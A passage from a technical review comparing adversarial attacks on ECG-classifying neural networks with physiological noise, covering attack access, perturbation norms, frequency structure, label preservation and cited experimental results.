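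The clinic could also send in another patient's ECG. But Chen and colleagues point out that ECGs are almost as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could catch the swap by comparing the recording with the real patient's earlier ones. A small perturbation leaves those personal features in place. Borderline cases would be the safest to alter, because even an expert reviewer couldn't be certain the network's answer was wrong.

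A drug company could also alter wearable recordings made after treatment to improve a trial's result, and a doctor might cheat an approval algorithm to get a patient a treatment they need. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (Ono, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) adds the example of patients who hide an arrhythmia to avoid the cost of treating it.

The attacks differ in the access they need:

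| Attack | Knowledge of the network | Access to the ECG |
|---|---|---|
| fast gradient sign method, PGD, SAP, ECGadv on stored recordings | the weights | the file, before classification |
| transferred attack | a similar network, or enough answers to train one | the file, before classification |
| boundary attack, HopSkipJump | answers to many queries | the file, before classification |
| perturbation added during recording | the weights, in the published tests | the device or its surroundings |

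Medical Xpress reports that Han and colleagues thought a hacker would struggle to repeat their attack on a real device, because it requires direct access to the data. This is a serious obstacle for an outsider, but the clinic in the fraud example already has the ECG file and would need only the model's weights, a good substitute network or permission to send the model many queries.

In 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote that advanced adversarial attacks had not yet appeared in health care, but that cruder manipulation was rampant. One example was "upcoding", in which a provider bills for a more expensive service than the one it delivered. They put medical fraud at $250 billion a year, which shows that there is a motive for adversarial attacks but not that fraudsters need gradient-based methods.

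### A test on a real person

Ono and colleagues tested whether an attack would work outside a simulation. They attacked a convolutional network that sorts single beats into the five usual classes. They designed short perturbations to make the network classify any beat as supraventricular or ventricular, and added them to the signal while a device recorded a healthy volunteer's ECG.

In simulation, the perturbations succeeded on up to 65.4% of beats when the target label was supraventricular and 56.2% when it was ventricular. On the volunteer, ten two-minute trials were run for each target, with 40 attempts per trial. The attack added an average of only about five supraventricular labels or three ventricular ones per trial, success rates of roughly 12% and 8%. Even without an attack, the network wrongly labelled about 12 of the volunteer's beats as supraventricular in two minutes, more than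 twice as many as the attack added.

Ono and colleagues conclude that an attacker would need physical access to the device and inside knowledge of the network, which makes hospital staff the most likely attackers. A specialist who looked at the trace would also notice the noise. The experiment used only one volunteer and one network, so it cannot rule out a better attack. But it suggests that the simulated success rates of Chen and colleagues, all above 97%, are weak evidence of how well an attack would work on a real device.

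### Easier ways to cheat

Many security researchers doubt that attackers would go to this much trouble. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) discusses the popular example of a stop sign altered to confuse a self-driving car. An attacker who wants a crash can knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and works on every car. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would need an invisible change, and found no convincing case. They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and waits for the network to make a mistake.

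An attacker doesn't always need to compute a perturbation to get an ECG misclassified. The network that Han and colleagues attacked was wrong on 12% of unaltered test recordings. At that rate, a clinic with 1,000 recordings would already have about 120 errors that an attacker could exploit. A patient who wants to cause a false alarm can also tense an arm or tug at an electrode.

Evidence from other fields supports the doubters. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security teams have therefore given adversarial defences low priority. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about software that detects network intrusions, where real attackers can't see the model's gradients.

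The objection is convincing when the attacker is a stranger who wants to harm a patient. It is weaker for insurance fraud, because an auditor may later look at the trace, and a visibly disturbed or swapped ECG could expose the clinic. Finlayson and his co-authors expect fraudsters to begin with swapped recordings and move on to adversarial perturbations only after insurers learn to detect the swaps. This is plausible, but it assumes that insurers will rely on such networks. *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, the 2020 journal version of the work by Han, Hu and colleagues, limits its warning in a similar way, advising particular care where someone has an incentive to cause a wrong diagnosis.

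Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are also reasons to study these attacks that don't involve attackers. An attack can reveal what a network relies on. In tests by Chen and colleagues, small ripples made the network classify atrial fibrillation as normal, but they did not mislead cardiologists who went by the intervals between peaks. Either the network gave those intervals too little weight, or small ripples could disrupt how it measured them. Its accuracy on clean recordings would not have revealed either fault.

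Such a fault may still be harmless in everyday use. Finlayson and colleagues stress that adversarial noise would almost never arise by accident, so a successful attack doesn't show how often muscle artefact or a loose electrode would cause the same error.

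## How much disturbance it takes to cause an error

An attacker can change a network's diagnosis with far less energy than random noise would need, because the attacker puts all of it where the network is most sensitive. The energy of a disturbance n is the sum of its squared voltages, and the square root of that sum is its norm:

‖n‖ = √(Σ nₜ²)

For a recording with d samples, a disturbance's norm is √d times its root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude. Two disturbances with equal norms therefore give that recording the same SNR, so the norm is a fair way to compare their severity.

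### One direction among thousands

The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes. It multiplies each sample by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

s(x) = w·x + b

Suppose a positive score means atrial fibrillation, and the classifier correctly gives recording x a positive score. The boundary between the two diagnoses is where the score is zero, and x lies at a distance r = s(x)/‖w‖ from it. A disturbance n changes the score by w·n. If u is w scaled to length 1, then u·n is the part of the disturbance that lies along the classifier's sensitive direction, and the diagnosis changes once

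u·n < −r

An attacker can reach the boundary with the perturbation n = −r·u, which has norm r, and cross it with a slightly larger perturbation in the same direction. No perturbation with norm below r can reach the boundary, because |u·n| is at most the norm of n.

Random noise wastes most of its energy. Isotropic noise, such as independent Gaussian values with the same standard deviation, is equally likely to point in any direction. A recording of d samples has d perpendicular directions, and u can be one of them. Noise with norm R divides its energy, R², equally among them on average, so the average of (u·n)² is R²/d and the typical size of u·n is R/√d. For that to reach r, the norm has to be

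R = r·√d

At this norm, the noise changes the diagnosis about 16% of the time. Half of the noise samples move the score away from the decision boundary, and many of the rest don't move it far enough to cross. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) established this √d gap between random and adversarial perturbations for linear classifiers.

A 30-second recording at 300 samples per second has d = 9,000 samples. To cause an error, random noise then needs about √9,000 ≈ 95 times the norm of an adversarial perturbation, or 9,000 times the energy. With only four samples, it would need twice the norm.

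### Partial control, and noise in a narrow band

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied a case between the two, which they call semi-random noise. Chance picks m independent directions, and the attacker finds the best perturbation that combines them. The norm needed is about

r·√(d/m)

Here m is the number of directions the attacker can control. If m = d, the attacker controls every direction and needs a disturbance of only size r. If m = 1, the attacker can only scale or flip a single random disturbance, and the size needed is again about √d times larger. The formula holds because m random directions contain, on average, a fraction m/d of the squared length of u.

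An attacker who controls 1% of the directions, 90 random ones out of 9,000, needs a norm of only 10r to cause an error. Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four combinations of image network and dataset, with m between d/100 and d. The average norm they measured was always within 10% of the prediction.

Physiological noise is random but concentrated in certain frequencies, so it can cause an error at a much smaller norm than isotropic noise. Suppose noise n of norm R spreads its energy evenly over k directions, and the classifier's sensitive direction u lies in their span. The average of (u·n)² is then R²/k, so the noise needs a norm of only about r·√k to cause an error.

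For a frequency band, k is twice the band's width in hertz times the length of the recording in seconds. In a 30-second recording, the full range of 0 to 150 Hz gives 2 × 150 × 30 = 9,000, which is the number of samples. A 20 Hz band gives 1,200, whose square root is about 35.

| Disturbance of a 30-second recording | Norm needed |
|---|---|
| attack with full control | r |
| attack with 90 random directions | 10r |
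| random noise in a 20 Hz band that contains the sensitive direction | about 35r |
| random noise at all frequencies | about 95r |

If only a quarter of the squared length of u lies in the 20 Hz band, the noise must have twice the norm, about 69r, to change a linear classifier's diagnosis. If none of it lies there, noise in that band cannot change the diagnosis at any strength.

The drift test in *TRACE* may be an extreme example of concentrated noise. *TRACE* added the same wave to all twelve leads, so the wave's energy lay along a single direction. This may help explain why the drift did so much more harm than Gaussian noise, though the drift also had more power.

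### From an error rate to a distance

Accuracy in noise can be used to estimate the distance r. If each sample of the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then u·n is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however long the recording. The error rate is therefore μ = Φ(−r/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value falls below z. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turn this around:

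r = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 50 µV makes a classifier wrong on 1% of the noisy copies of a recording. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the norm of the whole adversarial perturbation, r, is about 116 µV. The noise has a typical norm of 50 × √9,000, or about 4,740 µV. Spread evenly over the recording's 9,000 samples, the adversarial perturbation is about 1.2 µV per sample. For a signal with an RMS amplitude of 200 µV, the SNR is 12 dB with the noise and 44 dB with the attack.

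An even spread assumes that the classifier gives every sample a weight of the same size. If all the weight were in a tenth of the samples, such as those around the QRS complexes, the attack would have to change each of those by about 3.9 µV, but its norm would still be 116 µV.

By the same formula, a good result in random noise is only weak evidence of robustness to attacks. If a classifier gets all of 1,000 noisy copies right, its true error rate is probably below 0.3%, which puts r above about 137 µV, or 1.4 µV per sample. Testing ten times as many copies would raise this lower bound only slightly.

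Ford and colleagues tested the formula on image networks. For each image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances to these errors were close to the formula's prediction. Small adversarial perturbations are therefore what one would expect from a nearly flat boundary and a small error rate in noise, and do not require a strangely shaped boundary.

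### Where the flat boundary fails

A network's boundary is curved, and even a slight curve can matter. Noise with a norm of 95r moves a recording almost parallel to the boundary. If the boundary curves around the recording like the inside of a sphere with a radius of 4,500r, that movement alone is enough to reach it. An attack moves the recording only a distance r, over which the same boundary is nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues therefore prove their result for networks only when the curvature is small, and the limit on curvature gets stricter as m/d falls.

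In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) show how inaccurate the flat picture can be. They found a small successful attack on each of many images, then tried 2,000 random perturbations with norms up to 2, 5 or 10 times as large. For networks that separate pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, at least one random perturbation succeeded on 0.2%, 2.6% and 41% of the vulnerable test images, respectively.

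These images have 3,072 numbers each. If the boundary were flat and at the distance of the attack, 2,000 random tries at ten times the attack's norm should cause an error on only about one image in 30,000, but they did so on 41%. Either the attacks failed to find much closer errors, or the boundaries curved towards the images. The gap between attacks and random noise was still large, but much smaller than the √d formula implies.

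The gap can also disappear. Sutton and colleagues show that if typical inputs lie very close to the boundary, random noise has a fair chance of pushing them across, even in high dimensions. An ECG that a network barely classifies as atrial fibrillation is this close to the boundary, so weak noise may change the diagnosis almost half the time.

A flat boundary also cannot explain error rates above 50%. Isotropic noise is as likely to raise a linear score as to lower it, so at most half of the noisy copies of a correctly classified recording can be misclassified. Real systems can exceed that rate. The RR-interval classifier that relied on wqrs did so under muscle artefact at 0 dB, where the artefact had changed the detected beats in a consistent direction.

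Several boundaries may also surround one input. For a photograph of a panda in Ford and colleagues' paper, the formula estimated a distance of 0.246 to one wrong class, and PGD found that class at 0.189, but another attack found a different wrong class at 0.024. Noise that mostly produces one kind of error can therefore give a poor estimate of the distance to another kind.

They also found an exception to the link between robustness to adversarial perturbations and robustness to random noise. After adversarial training on handwritten digits, one network resisted small perturbations, but its accuracy in strong Gaussian noise was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to turn each pixel black or white, which erases small changes but not large ones. ECG voltages don't fall into two levels, so an ECG network is less likely to learn to do this.

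One version of Ford's relation holds even when the boundary isn't flat. For any classifier that is wrong on a share μ of noisy copies, with μ below half, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. In the example above, an attacker could change the diagnosis of at least half of the noisy copies with a perturbation of no more than 116 µV. The guarantee doesn't cover the clean original.

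### One ECG network under attack and under noise

*A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Liang, 2021) comes closest to a direct comparison of adversarial attacks and random noise on ECGs. Ma and Liang tested the same convolutional networks with PGD, with SAP (the smoothed version of PGD) and with white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies. One network classified single beats from MIT-BIH, each 187 samples long. The other classified CPSC 2018 recordings, using eight leads.

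The limit in the table is the largest change allowed to any sample, on a scale where the tallest deflection is 1. The figures are accuracies for networks with ordinary training:

| Dataset | Limit | PGD | SAP | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH (93.8% without disturbance) | 0.01 | 76.3% | 84.9% | 93.8% |
| | 0.05 | 1.6% | 18.0% | 93.2% |
| | 0.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74.3% |
| CPSC 2018 (79.6% without disturbance) | 0.001 | 63.3% | 77.6% | not tested |
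| | 0.05 | 0.0% | 8.0% | 75.1% |
| | 0.2 | not tested | not tested | 63.3% |

With perturbations limited to 0.05, white noise barely affected the beat classifier, while PGD made it misclassify nearly every beat. SAP did less damage than PGD, partly because its limit applies before smoothing, which then shrinks the perturbation.

Disturbances with the same limit can differ in energy. PGD can move each sample by up to the limit, so its RMS amplitude is at most the limit. The white noise was uniformly distributed between the negative and positive limits, so its RMS amplitude was the limit divided by √3. On MIT-BIH, PGD at 0.01 and white noise at 0.3 lowered accuracy by similar amounts, although the noise had at least 17 times the RMS amplitude. On CPSC 2018, PGD at 0.001 and white noise at 0.2 both brought accuracy to 63.3%, although the noise had at least 115 times the RMS amplitude.

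These ratios are consistent with the dimension argument. For an input of 187 values, √d is about 14. A ten-second CPSC recording with eight leads at 500 samples per second has 40,000 values, so √d is 200. The gap was much wider for the longer input, as the √d formula implies, though the two networks also differ in design and training data.

In the CPSC result, white noise at 0.2 and PGD at 0.001 cause the same loss of accuracy. For a trace with a tallest deflection of 1,000 µV and an RMS amplitude of 200 µV, the SNR is about 5 dB with the white noise and at least 46 dB with PGD.

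However, white noise is a poor substitute for physiological noise. At 500 samples per second, it spreads its energy from 0 to 250 Hz, mostly above the main frequencies of the heart's waves. Electrode motion and muscle artefacts would probably cause the same loss with less energy, so the true gap between attacks and physiological noise is likely to be smaller than 41 dB.

### The attack on CinC 2017 in microvolts

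Han and colleagues limited their perturbations to 10 but did not state the unit. The CinC 2017 file that Clifford and colleagues published for recording A01708 specifies 1,000 units per millivolt, so one unit of the raw data is 1 µV. The limit is 10 µV if the attack worked on the raw values rather than a rescaled copy. Jia and Liao (2025) also interpret it as 10 µV in *SCAR*.

A perturbation that changes no sample by more than 10 µV has an RMS amplitude of at most 10 µV. If the signal's RMS amplitude is 200 µV, the SNR is at least

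20 · log₁₀(200/10) ≈ 26 dB

Physiological noise at 5 dB has an RMS amplitude of about 112 µV, so it has over 120 times the power of the strongest perturbation the attack allowed. Yet the attack changed 74% of the correct diagnoses, while recorded noise at 5 to 10 dB lowered the F1 score of Venton's scalogram networks by only about 0.1.

The contrast is sharper when the SNRs are nearly equal. Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the input of their beat classifier, DeepArrhythmia, and its accuracy hardly changed. The SNR was 24 dB, which is slightly more noise than the attack's 26 dB. But DeepArrhythmia is a different network with a different task, and it was given the correct R-peak positions.

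No published experiment appears to have tested one ECG network with both recorded physiological noise and an adversarial attack at matched SNRs. Venton and colleagues, in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological ECG noise*, left the effect of imperceptible changes on their networks to further work. Any comparison in decibels therefore has to combine separate studies that used different networks, recordings and scores. The exact size of the gap is unknown, but its direction is hardly in doubt, since the gap is so large and Ma and Liang found the same direction on single networks.

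The dimension argument also implies that random noise is unlikely to bring a recording back across the decision boundary after a successful attack, because little of the noise points in that direction. Han and colleagues took one successful perturbation, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 units, and smoothed and clipped the result. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the network misclassified every resulting recording. Adding noise still produced adversarial examples for 87.6% of the recordings they had attacked successfully.

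An attacker who cannot tailor the perturbation to the recording needs a much larger one. Jia and Liao looked for a single perturbation that would work on every patient, and report that a limit of 10 µV was too small because heartbeats differ so much between people. They allowed 100 µV on the limb leads and one chest lead, and 200 µV on the other chest leads. Within these limits, the perturbation fooled the network used to build it 82% of the time. For a signal of 200 µV RMS, the SNR could be as low as 6 dB at the 100 µV limit and 0 dB at the 200 µV limit, which is within the range of ordinary physiological noise. The perturbation also resembles the ST elevation of a heart attack and could mislead a cardiologist, so it may not be label-preserving.

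### Severity and expected harm

Severity per unit of energy measures how much damage a disturbance of a given size does. Adversarial perturbations are clearly worse by this measure. The harm to patients also depends on how often each disturbance occurs and what the resulting errors cost:

expected harm = frequency × chance of an error × cost of the error

In *Enhance CNN Robustness Against Noises for Classification of 12-Lead ECG*, Ma and Liang (2020) make a similar distinction, calling white noise much weaker than PGD but noting that it could often occur in the real world.

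The number of errors that noise or an attack causes depends on how often each occurs. About 23% of the PTB-XL training recordings had a noise flag, and Bender and colleagues' network was about three percentage points less accurate on flagged recordings. As a rough estimate, if both figures held for 10,000 hospital ECGs, 2,300 would be noisy and the noise would cause about 69 extra errors. An attack with a 74% success rate would cause as many errors if someone altered about 93 of the 10,000 recordings.

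So attackers would have to tamper with almost 1% of all recordings to do as much harm as this mild hospital noise, and nothing suggests that they tamper with that many. For a watch or patch, physiological noise probably does even more harm relative to attacks, because the wearer moves and the device may have only one lead.

Counting all errors equally may understate the harm of an attack, since an attacker can choose both the patient and the wrong diagnosis. Errors caused by noise are also easier to correct. If a patient's arm was tense, a second recording with the arm relaxed may give the correct answer, but a clinic that alters the files it submits can alter the second one too.

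The frequency of attacks is also harder to estimate than that of noise. A hospital can measure what share of its recordings are noisy, and that share will probably be similar next month. The number of attacks depends on how much people can gain from them, and it could rise quickly if insurers began to pay claims on a network's diagnosis alone.

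## How the two disturbances differ in structure

Two disturbances with the same energy can have very different shapes. Physiological noise and adversarial perturbations may differ in frequency, in timing relative to the heartbeat, in how much they depend on the network, and in how they affect a person reading the ECG. If they always differed in frequency, for example, a filter could separate them.

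### The frequency argument from image research

Compressing images to remove high frequencies, which in a photograph means fine detail, failed as a defence against adversarial perturbations. Several teams had proposed it because many researchers supposed that these perturbations consist mainly of high frequencies. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes et al., 2019) explains the failure.

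Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness to fine stripes. Yin and colleagues added one pattern at a time to test images, all with the same norm, and recorded the error rate. Networks with ordinary training were highly sensitive to every pattern except the broadest. Fine detail was also useful for classification. A network given only the high frequencies of ImageNet photographs, which people can barely see, still classified more than half of them correctly.

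The team then measured the frequencies in PGD perturbations against the same kind of network and found the energy spread about evenly over all frequencies. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, so the perturbations looked high-frequency by comparison. Removing the high frequencies would not stop an attacker, though, because the network was also sensitive to most of the remaining ones. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) likewise found that neither high nor low frequencies alone account for adversarial perturbations of images.

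A disturbance's frequency spectrum also leaves out part of its structure. It shows how strong each frequency is but not how the waves line up, so a sharp jolt and a steady hiss can have the same spectrum. Yin and colleagues trained an image classifier on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog, and its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%.

### Frequencies in ECG attacks

More than 90% of an ECG's energy lies between 0.5 and 35 Hz, according to *Practical intelligent diagnostic algorithm for wearable 12-lead ECG via self-supervised learning*. The table compares this range with the frequency ranges of the disturbances. The electrode motion range comes from Ono and colleagues, and the SAP range comes from a calculation explained below.

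| Signal | Main frequencies |
|---|---|
| heartbeat | 0.5–35 Hz |
| baseline wander | below 0.5 Hz |
| electrode motion artefact | 1–10 Hz |
| muscle artefact | about 30–300 Hz |
| SAP | mostly below 20 Hz |
| SCAR | below 15 Hz |

Jia and Liao designed their universal perturbation, SCAR, to stay below 15 Hz. An ordinary PGD perturbation of an ECG, whose spectrum they also plotted, contained much more high-frequency energy.

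Studies of other signals differ on the frequencies of gradient-sign attacks. In *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025), a study of radio signals, perturbations from PGD and the fast gradient sign method had energy across the whole band. A filter that kept only the signal's own band lowered these attacks' success rates by more than 50 percentage points, but lowered the rate of an attack designed for that band by less than 3. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports that the fast gradient sign method produces mostly low-frequency perturbations, such as square waves.

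Both results are plausible, because the spectrum depends on how often the gradient changes sign. If the sign changes at almost every sample, the perturbation resembles high-frequency noise. If the sign stays the same for a tenth of a second at a time, the perturbation is a 5 Hz square wave, which has sharp corners but about 81% of its energy at 5 Hz.

The spectrum of SAP depends on its smoothing kernels. At 300 samples per second, the five kernels that Han and colleagues used keep 94% of a wave's amplitude at 5 Hz, 41% at 20 Hz, 17% at 40 Hz and 3% at 100 Hz. If the list θ had equal power at all frequencies, about 87% of the energy left after smoothing would be below 20 Hz. The actual share depends on θ, but SAP probably overlaps much more with the heart's waves and with electrode motion than with muscle artefact. Muscle artefact has the higher frequencies here, although image research usually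 associates high frequencies with adversarial perturbations.

There is less evidence about which frequencies ECG networks are sensitive to. No published study appears to have repeated Yin's test on an arrhythmia classifier. *KecNet* comes closest. Each filter in its network's first layer passes one band of frequencies, and after training on MIT-BIH, the filters' combined response had two peaks, one mainly between 0 and 15 Hz. This suggests that the frequencies available to SAP and SCAR matter for classification, but the first layer's response does not show which frequencies change the final diagnosis. Results from images may also not carry over to ECGs at the lowest frequencies. The broadest patterns did little harm to the performance of Yin's image networks, while a 0.2 Hz wave made the convolutional ECG networks in *TRACE* perform much worse.

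### Alignment with the heartbeat

Muscles tense and electrodes shift at any point in the heart's cycle. An electrode jolt that falls on a QRS complex may distort it only slightly, but the same jolt 0.4 seconds later can look like an extra beat. A noise stress test that adds noise at random times therefore averages over harmless and harmful positions.

An attacker who targets one stored recording calculates the gradient from that recording, so each rise and fall of the perturbation has a fixed rather than random position relative to the beats. The attack may fail if the perturbation is shifted by half a beat.

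An adversarial perturbation can work without this alignment. Ono and colleagues designed short perturbations to work at any position in a beat, but these tended to be larger and less smooth than earlier ECG perturbations. The team also had to limit the perturbations' height, because tall ones, like electrode motion, made the beat-finding software detect beats that did not exist. Precise alignment is therefore typical of small attacks on stored recordings.

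### Dependence on the network

Adversarial perturbations, unlike muscle noise, change when the network is retrained. Yin and colleagues computed PGD perturbations for an adversarially trained network and found that their energy had shifted to low frequencies, with a distribution resembling that of natural images.

An attack may still work on a network for which nobody designed it. Jia and Liao built SCAR on one convolutional network and tried it on two others. For comparison, they made another universal perturbation with the same limits on size and frequency, but applied the filter only after computing it. These are the success rates on PTB-XL:

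| Network | SCAR | Filtered afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| the network used to build the attack | 82.5% | 80.3% |
| ResNet | 58.1% | 16.6% |
| convolutional network with a transformer | 31.0% | 34.8% |

The two perturbations were almost equally successful on the network used to generate them, but only SCAR worked well on ResNet. Part of what SCAR exploits is therefore common to several networks, and part is specific to the original one. Physiological noise is not generated using a network, but the harm it does also varies between networks.

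### A region of errors around one attack

The re-noising experiment by Han and colleagues, in which all 1,000 noisy variants of one adversarial example still fooled the network, also gives some idea of the shape of the errors. If x is the original recording, x_adv the adversarial example, δ the added noise and K a SAP smoothing kernel, each variant is

x'_adv = x + Clip((1/m) · Σ (x_adv + δ − x) ⊛ K(sᵢ, σᵢ))

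Applying this noise to x_adv 1,000 times never restored the correct diagnosis, so the true rate of correct diagnosis is probably below 0.3%. The classifier therefore misdiagnoses nearly all the signals that this noise can produce from x_adv. If x_adv had been an isolated error, almost any change would have restored the correct diagnosis.

Han and colleagues also took pairs of variants whose traces crossed and joined the left part of one to the right part of the other. The network also misclassified these hybrids. Such regions seem common, given the 87.6% success rate of re-noising across the attacked recordings.

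However, the regions may be small. Smoothing with these kernels reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 5 units to about 1.5. If a unit is 1 µV, the physiological noise in the earlier 5 dB example is more than 70 times as strong.

The experiment also doesn't show that natural noise can reach these regions, because every variant started inside one. Suppose the boundary between two diagnoses is 100 µV from the clean recording along the network's sensitive direction, the attack moves the recording 20 µV past it, and noise shifts recordings along that direction with a standard deviation of 5 µV. The noise would have to move the attacked recording back by four standard deviations to undo the attack, which happens about three times in 100,000. It would have to move the clean recording forward by twenty to cause the same error, which practically never happens. The noise could therefore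 leave all 1,000 variants misclassified without causing an error in the clean recording. Testing whether natural noise reaches the region would require adding recorded noise to the clean recording.

### When noise defeats human readers

Attackers try to keep the human reader's diagnosis the same, but nothing limits physiological noise in this way. Hibbitt, Brimicombe and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation*, compared how two very experienced cardiologists read 1,843 ECGs. People aged 65 and over had made the 30-second recordings at home with a handheld device. The cardiologists could answer atrial fibrillation, no atrial fibrillation, or "cannot exclude" it:

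| Recording quality | Same answer | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| adequate (1,704 recordings) | 88.0% | 0.61 |
| low (139 recordings) | 63.3% | 0.17 |

Weighted kappa gives less weight to disagreements that involve "cannot exclude". For the low-quality recordings, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.37, so the agreement may have been no better than chance. Noise had probably made many of these recordings impossible for any reader to diagnose, so a classifier's error on one of them is poor evidence of brittleness.

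The study didn't measure SNR, so this result doesn't give a limit in decibels. It also counted a recording as low quality if either cardiologist had said so, which makes some disagreement likely. The recordings came from people whom software and a nurse had picked out for possible atrial fibrillation, so even the good recordings were harder than average.

Readers also disagree about which recordings are unreadable. In *Validation of a novel smartphone-based photoplethysmographic method for ambulatory heart rhythm diagnostics*, 882 of 18,005 single-lead ECGs ended up in the "insufficient quality" group, and the readers had disagreed about whether 667 recordings belonged there.

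Noise can also mislead readers without removing the diagnosis. Knight (2001), in *Physician interpretation of electrocardiographic artifact that mimics ventricular tachycardia*, reports a survey of 766 doctors who saw a two-lead trace of an artefact that looked like ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles. Of the internists, 94% failed to recognise the artefact, as did 58% of the cardiologists and 38% of the electrophysiologists, who specialise in heart rhythm. Most electrophysiologists read the trace correctly, so it contained enough information, but a network that misread it would be making the same mistake as most of the cardiologists. Whether this artefact is label-preserving therefore depends on which readers set the standard.

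An artefact can often be recognised by the normal QRS complexes that continue underneath it. *Tremor Artifact Presenting as Pseudo-Ventricular Tachycardia* (Ul Haiy, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient whose tremor triggered an emergency call, although her pulse was a steady 93 and her QRS complexes were still visible.

Whether noise preserves the label also depends on how many leads are visible. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* presents an intensive-care recording in which six of seven leads looked like ventricular fibrillation, a form of cardiac arrest, while lead II showed a normal rhythm at 94 beats per minute. The artefact preserved the label for anyone who could see all seven leads, but not for someone watching only one of the other six. A single-lead network and a cardiologist with the full recording may therefore need different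 labels for the same noise.

### Errors on hard and easy cases

A wrong answer is easier to excuse on a recording that noise has made ambiguous than on a clear one. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, measured this difference with artificial images of curves. The network had to decide whether each curve crossed itself. A program drew the curves from lists of numbers, so the researchers could compute the correct label of any curve and estimate how much it had to change before that label changed.

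The network, trained on 66 million images, was 98.75% accurate. About 53% of its ordinary mistakes were on curves very close to the true boundary between the classes, compared with 6% of all curves. Small PGD changes to the pixels cut accuracy to 12.86%, and the resulting errors occurred almost anywhere, including on curves with an obvious crossing.

Kindermans and Staats then let the attacker change only the numbers that defined the curve, so every result was another natural curve. Accuracy under the most effective of these attacks was 94.8%, and the remaining errors were again closer than usual to the true boundary.

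If the same is true of ECGs, physiological noise should cause most of its errors on recordings that cardiologists also find difficult, while attacks should succeed on easy ones too. This is still a hypothesis because ECG networks train on far fewer examples, nobody can compute the true label of an altered ECG, and the ordinary mistakes in this experiment were on clean images.

For real ECGs, researchers have to use data to learn what a natural trace looks like. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) does this with one network that turns an ECG into a short list of numbers and another that turns the list back into an ECG. The attack changes only the list. The resulting ECG should look plausible, but it may fit a different diagnosis.

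### SCAR as a hard case

When SCAR caused a misclassification, the network's output was myocardial infarction (heart attack) 90.2% of the time. Jia and Liao attribute this to the false ST elevation SCAR adds to the trace. SCAR's size limits of 0.1 and 0.2 millivolts are close to the thresholds doctors commonly use for ST elevation.

If a cardiologist would also diagnose a heart attack from the altered trace, the perturbation is not label-preserving. The patient is still healthy and the false diagnosis could do harm, but the network has given the same diagnosis as a competent reader. The attack is then more like forging a medical record than testing the network for brittleness, and better training could not fix it without making the network miss real heart attacks.

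The evidence that SCAR would fool cardiologists is weak. Jia and Liao report that cardiologists considered perturbations within the limits plausible, but give no count of diagnoses. They also add the same perturbation to every recording and describe no step that aligns the beats. Hearts beat at different rates, so a bump that raises the ST segment in one beat should fall elsewhere in another. A careful reader might notice that the elevation appears in some beats and not others. Settling the question would require cardiologists to diagnose the altered traces without seeing the originals. Until then, SCAR's success rate is an upper limit on the errors that count as brittleness.

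### Choosing the worst natural noise

A search over recorded noise falls between random noise and a computed attack, because the noise is natural but its selection depends on the network. The tester tries many noise segments, slides each one along the ECG, varies its strength up to a limit, and keeps the combination of segment, position and strength that gives the network's highest loss.

Choosing among many noise segments can make rare errors easy to find. A half-hour noise record contains 180 separate ten-second segments. If each has an independent 1% chance of causing an error in a given ECG, there is an 84% chance that at least one will cause an error.

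Searching for the most harmful noise segment is still much weaker than a gradient attack. For a linear classifier with random noise, the most harmful of 180 segments moves the score about 2.7 times as far as a typical segment, and the most harmful of a million moves it about 4.9 times as far. In a ten-second recording with 3,000 samples, a gradient attack with the same energy moves the score about 55 times as far (√3,000). The experiment by Kindermans and Staats is consistent with this, since their attack did far less damage when it had to produce natural images.

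However, selection works better than this estimate suggests if a network is unusually sensitive to a simple pattern. Without using gradients, Yin and colleagues found single wave patterns that cut accuracy on ImageNet below 10%, although people could still recognise the pictures. For ECGs, a drift of a particular frequency or an electrode jolt at a particular moment might have a similar effect.

Selection also makes it harder to keep the label correct, because a search for the highest loss will favour segments that hide the P waves or cover the beats completely, where the network is bound to fail. Unless cardiologists read the selected recordings, the search may mostly find ECGs that nobody could diagnose.

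## Whether training against one disturbance protects against the other

Noise augmentation and adversarial training both train the network on disturbed recordings with the correct labels. Adversarial training often also makes a network more accurate in random noise, but noise augmentation gives little protection against adversarial attacks. It is still unclear whether adversarial training helps against recorded muscle artefact.

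### How the two kinds of training work

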